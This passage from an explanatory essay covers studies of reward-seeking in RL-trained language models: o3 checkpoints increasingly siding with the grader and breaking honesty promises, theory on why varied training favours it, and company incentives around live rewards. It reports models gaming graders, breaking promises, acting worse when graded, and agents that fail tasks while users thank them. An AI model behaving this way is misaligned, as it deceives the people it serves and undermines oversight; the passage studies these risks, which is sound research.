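where $\operatorname{logit}R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. When they tested the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party, it identified the right one on short coding tasks.

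They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little.

Another test made a model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after reading documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time after reading documents describing one that rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise about 87%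 of the time before it read any documents, so the difference came from the documents about rewarding honesty, which made it much more honest.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 had different training, and one failed replication doesn't show which difference matters.

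### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to work out when RL should have this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

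The basic idea comes from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population, also describes RL on small language models. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta \bar t=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,t)}{\bar r},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $t$ is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest. In the filter on support drafts, half the drafts were plain, and staff accepted 80% of the plain ones and 40% of the formal ones. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, so the plain share rises by 0.1/0.6, from 50% to 67%, just as it did before. A trait can spread in this way without causing the reward, as long as it tends to accompany outputs that earn one. In the experiments, the equation tracked the traits very well. A trait that no output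 displayed could not spread at all.

Variety matters because a narrow habit earns reward in only one kind of task. Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates, and each makes a successful habit 1% more common relative to its alternatives. If the updates are split evenly between two kinds of task, a narrow habit grows 145-fold, while a habit of guessing what the grader will reward grows about 21,000-fold because it helps in both. If guessing starts out 1,000 times rarer, it still ends up rarer. With ten kinds of task, each narrow habit grows less than threefold, and guessing overtakes them all. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and similarly finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Real habits overlap much more than these do, so the models support the idea that variety favors reward-seeking but don't show how much variety is too much.

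### From training runs to live products

A laboratory that gives up live rewards but continues RL in simulation avoids little of this danger. The o3 versions became more responsive to the grader without any live updates. Simulated training also uses far more attempts per task than live training can, and probably covers a wider range of tasks than a single product such as Tab. For a specialised product, live rewards may add only slightly to a tendency the model already has. A general chatbot is more worrying, because its users bring it every kind of task and one measure of approval covers them all.

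The live grader also differs in being partly the user, so a model that considers what the user will approve of is often doing its job. But pleasing the user and completing the task can differ when the user can't see the result, as with the simulated customers who thanked an agent that had failed to complete their requests. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and note that a chatbot trained on people's preferences may be most aware of its grader in conversation. Nobody appears to have run their test on a product before and after months of live updates.

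A reassuring result from simulated training may not hold in live training. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst simulated tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat, but on tasks without any hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the normal version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things if a prompt said that it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible. In live training, any conversation with a user might be graded. If the model learns this, its bad behaviour could spread to ordinary conversations.

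### A firm that bears part of the harm

A company can believe all of this and still train on live rewards. Let $g$ be its profit from doing so, $H$ the expected harm to everyone, and $s$ the share of that harm that the company itself bears through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. On financial grounds, it will abstain only if

$$sH>g.$$

Suppose the profit is \$10 million, the expected harm is \$40 million and the company bears a tenth of the harm. Its share is \$4 million, which is less than the profit, so it goes ahead. If a study convinced its managers that the harm was twice as large, its share would rise to \$8 million and it would still go ahead.

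The same study could make them spend more on precautions. A \$3 million monitoring system that halves the harm would save the company \$2 million at the first estimate, which is less than its price, but \$4 million at the second. Safety research can therefore change how a company uses rewards well before it leads the company to give them up. OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update fits this pattern, since it added tests but kept the thumbs ratings.

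The share $s$ differs from one fault to another. A coding agent that only pretends to fix bugs will drive customers away, so its maker has good reason to stop it. A chatbot that encourages someone to leave a partner may keep its user, while most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the terms of service. The profit $g$ also depends on competitors. If \$8 million of the \$10 million would come from customers taken from rivals that plan to do the same, a rule binding all of them would cost each company only about \$2 million. That is less than the \$4 million of harm it would avoid, so a company that would never abstain alone could gain from the rule.
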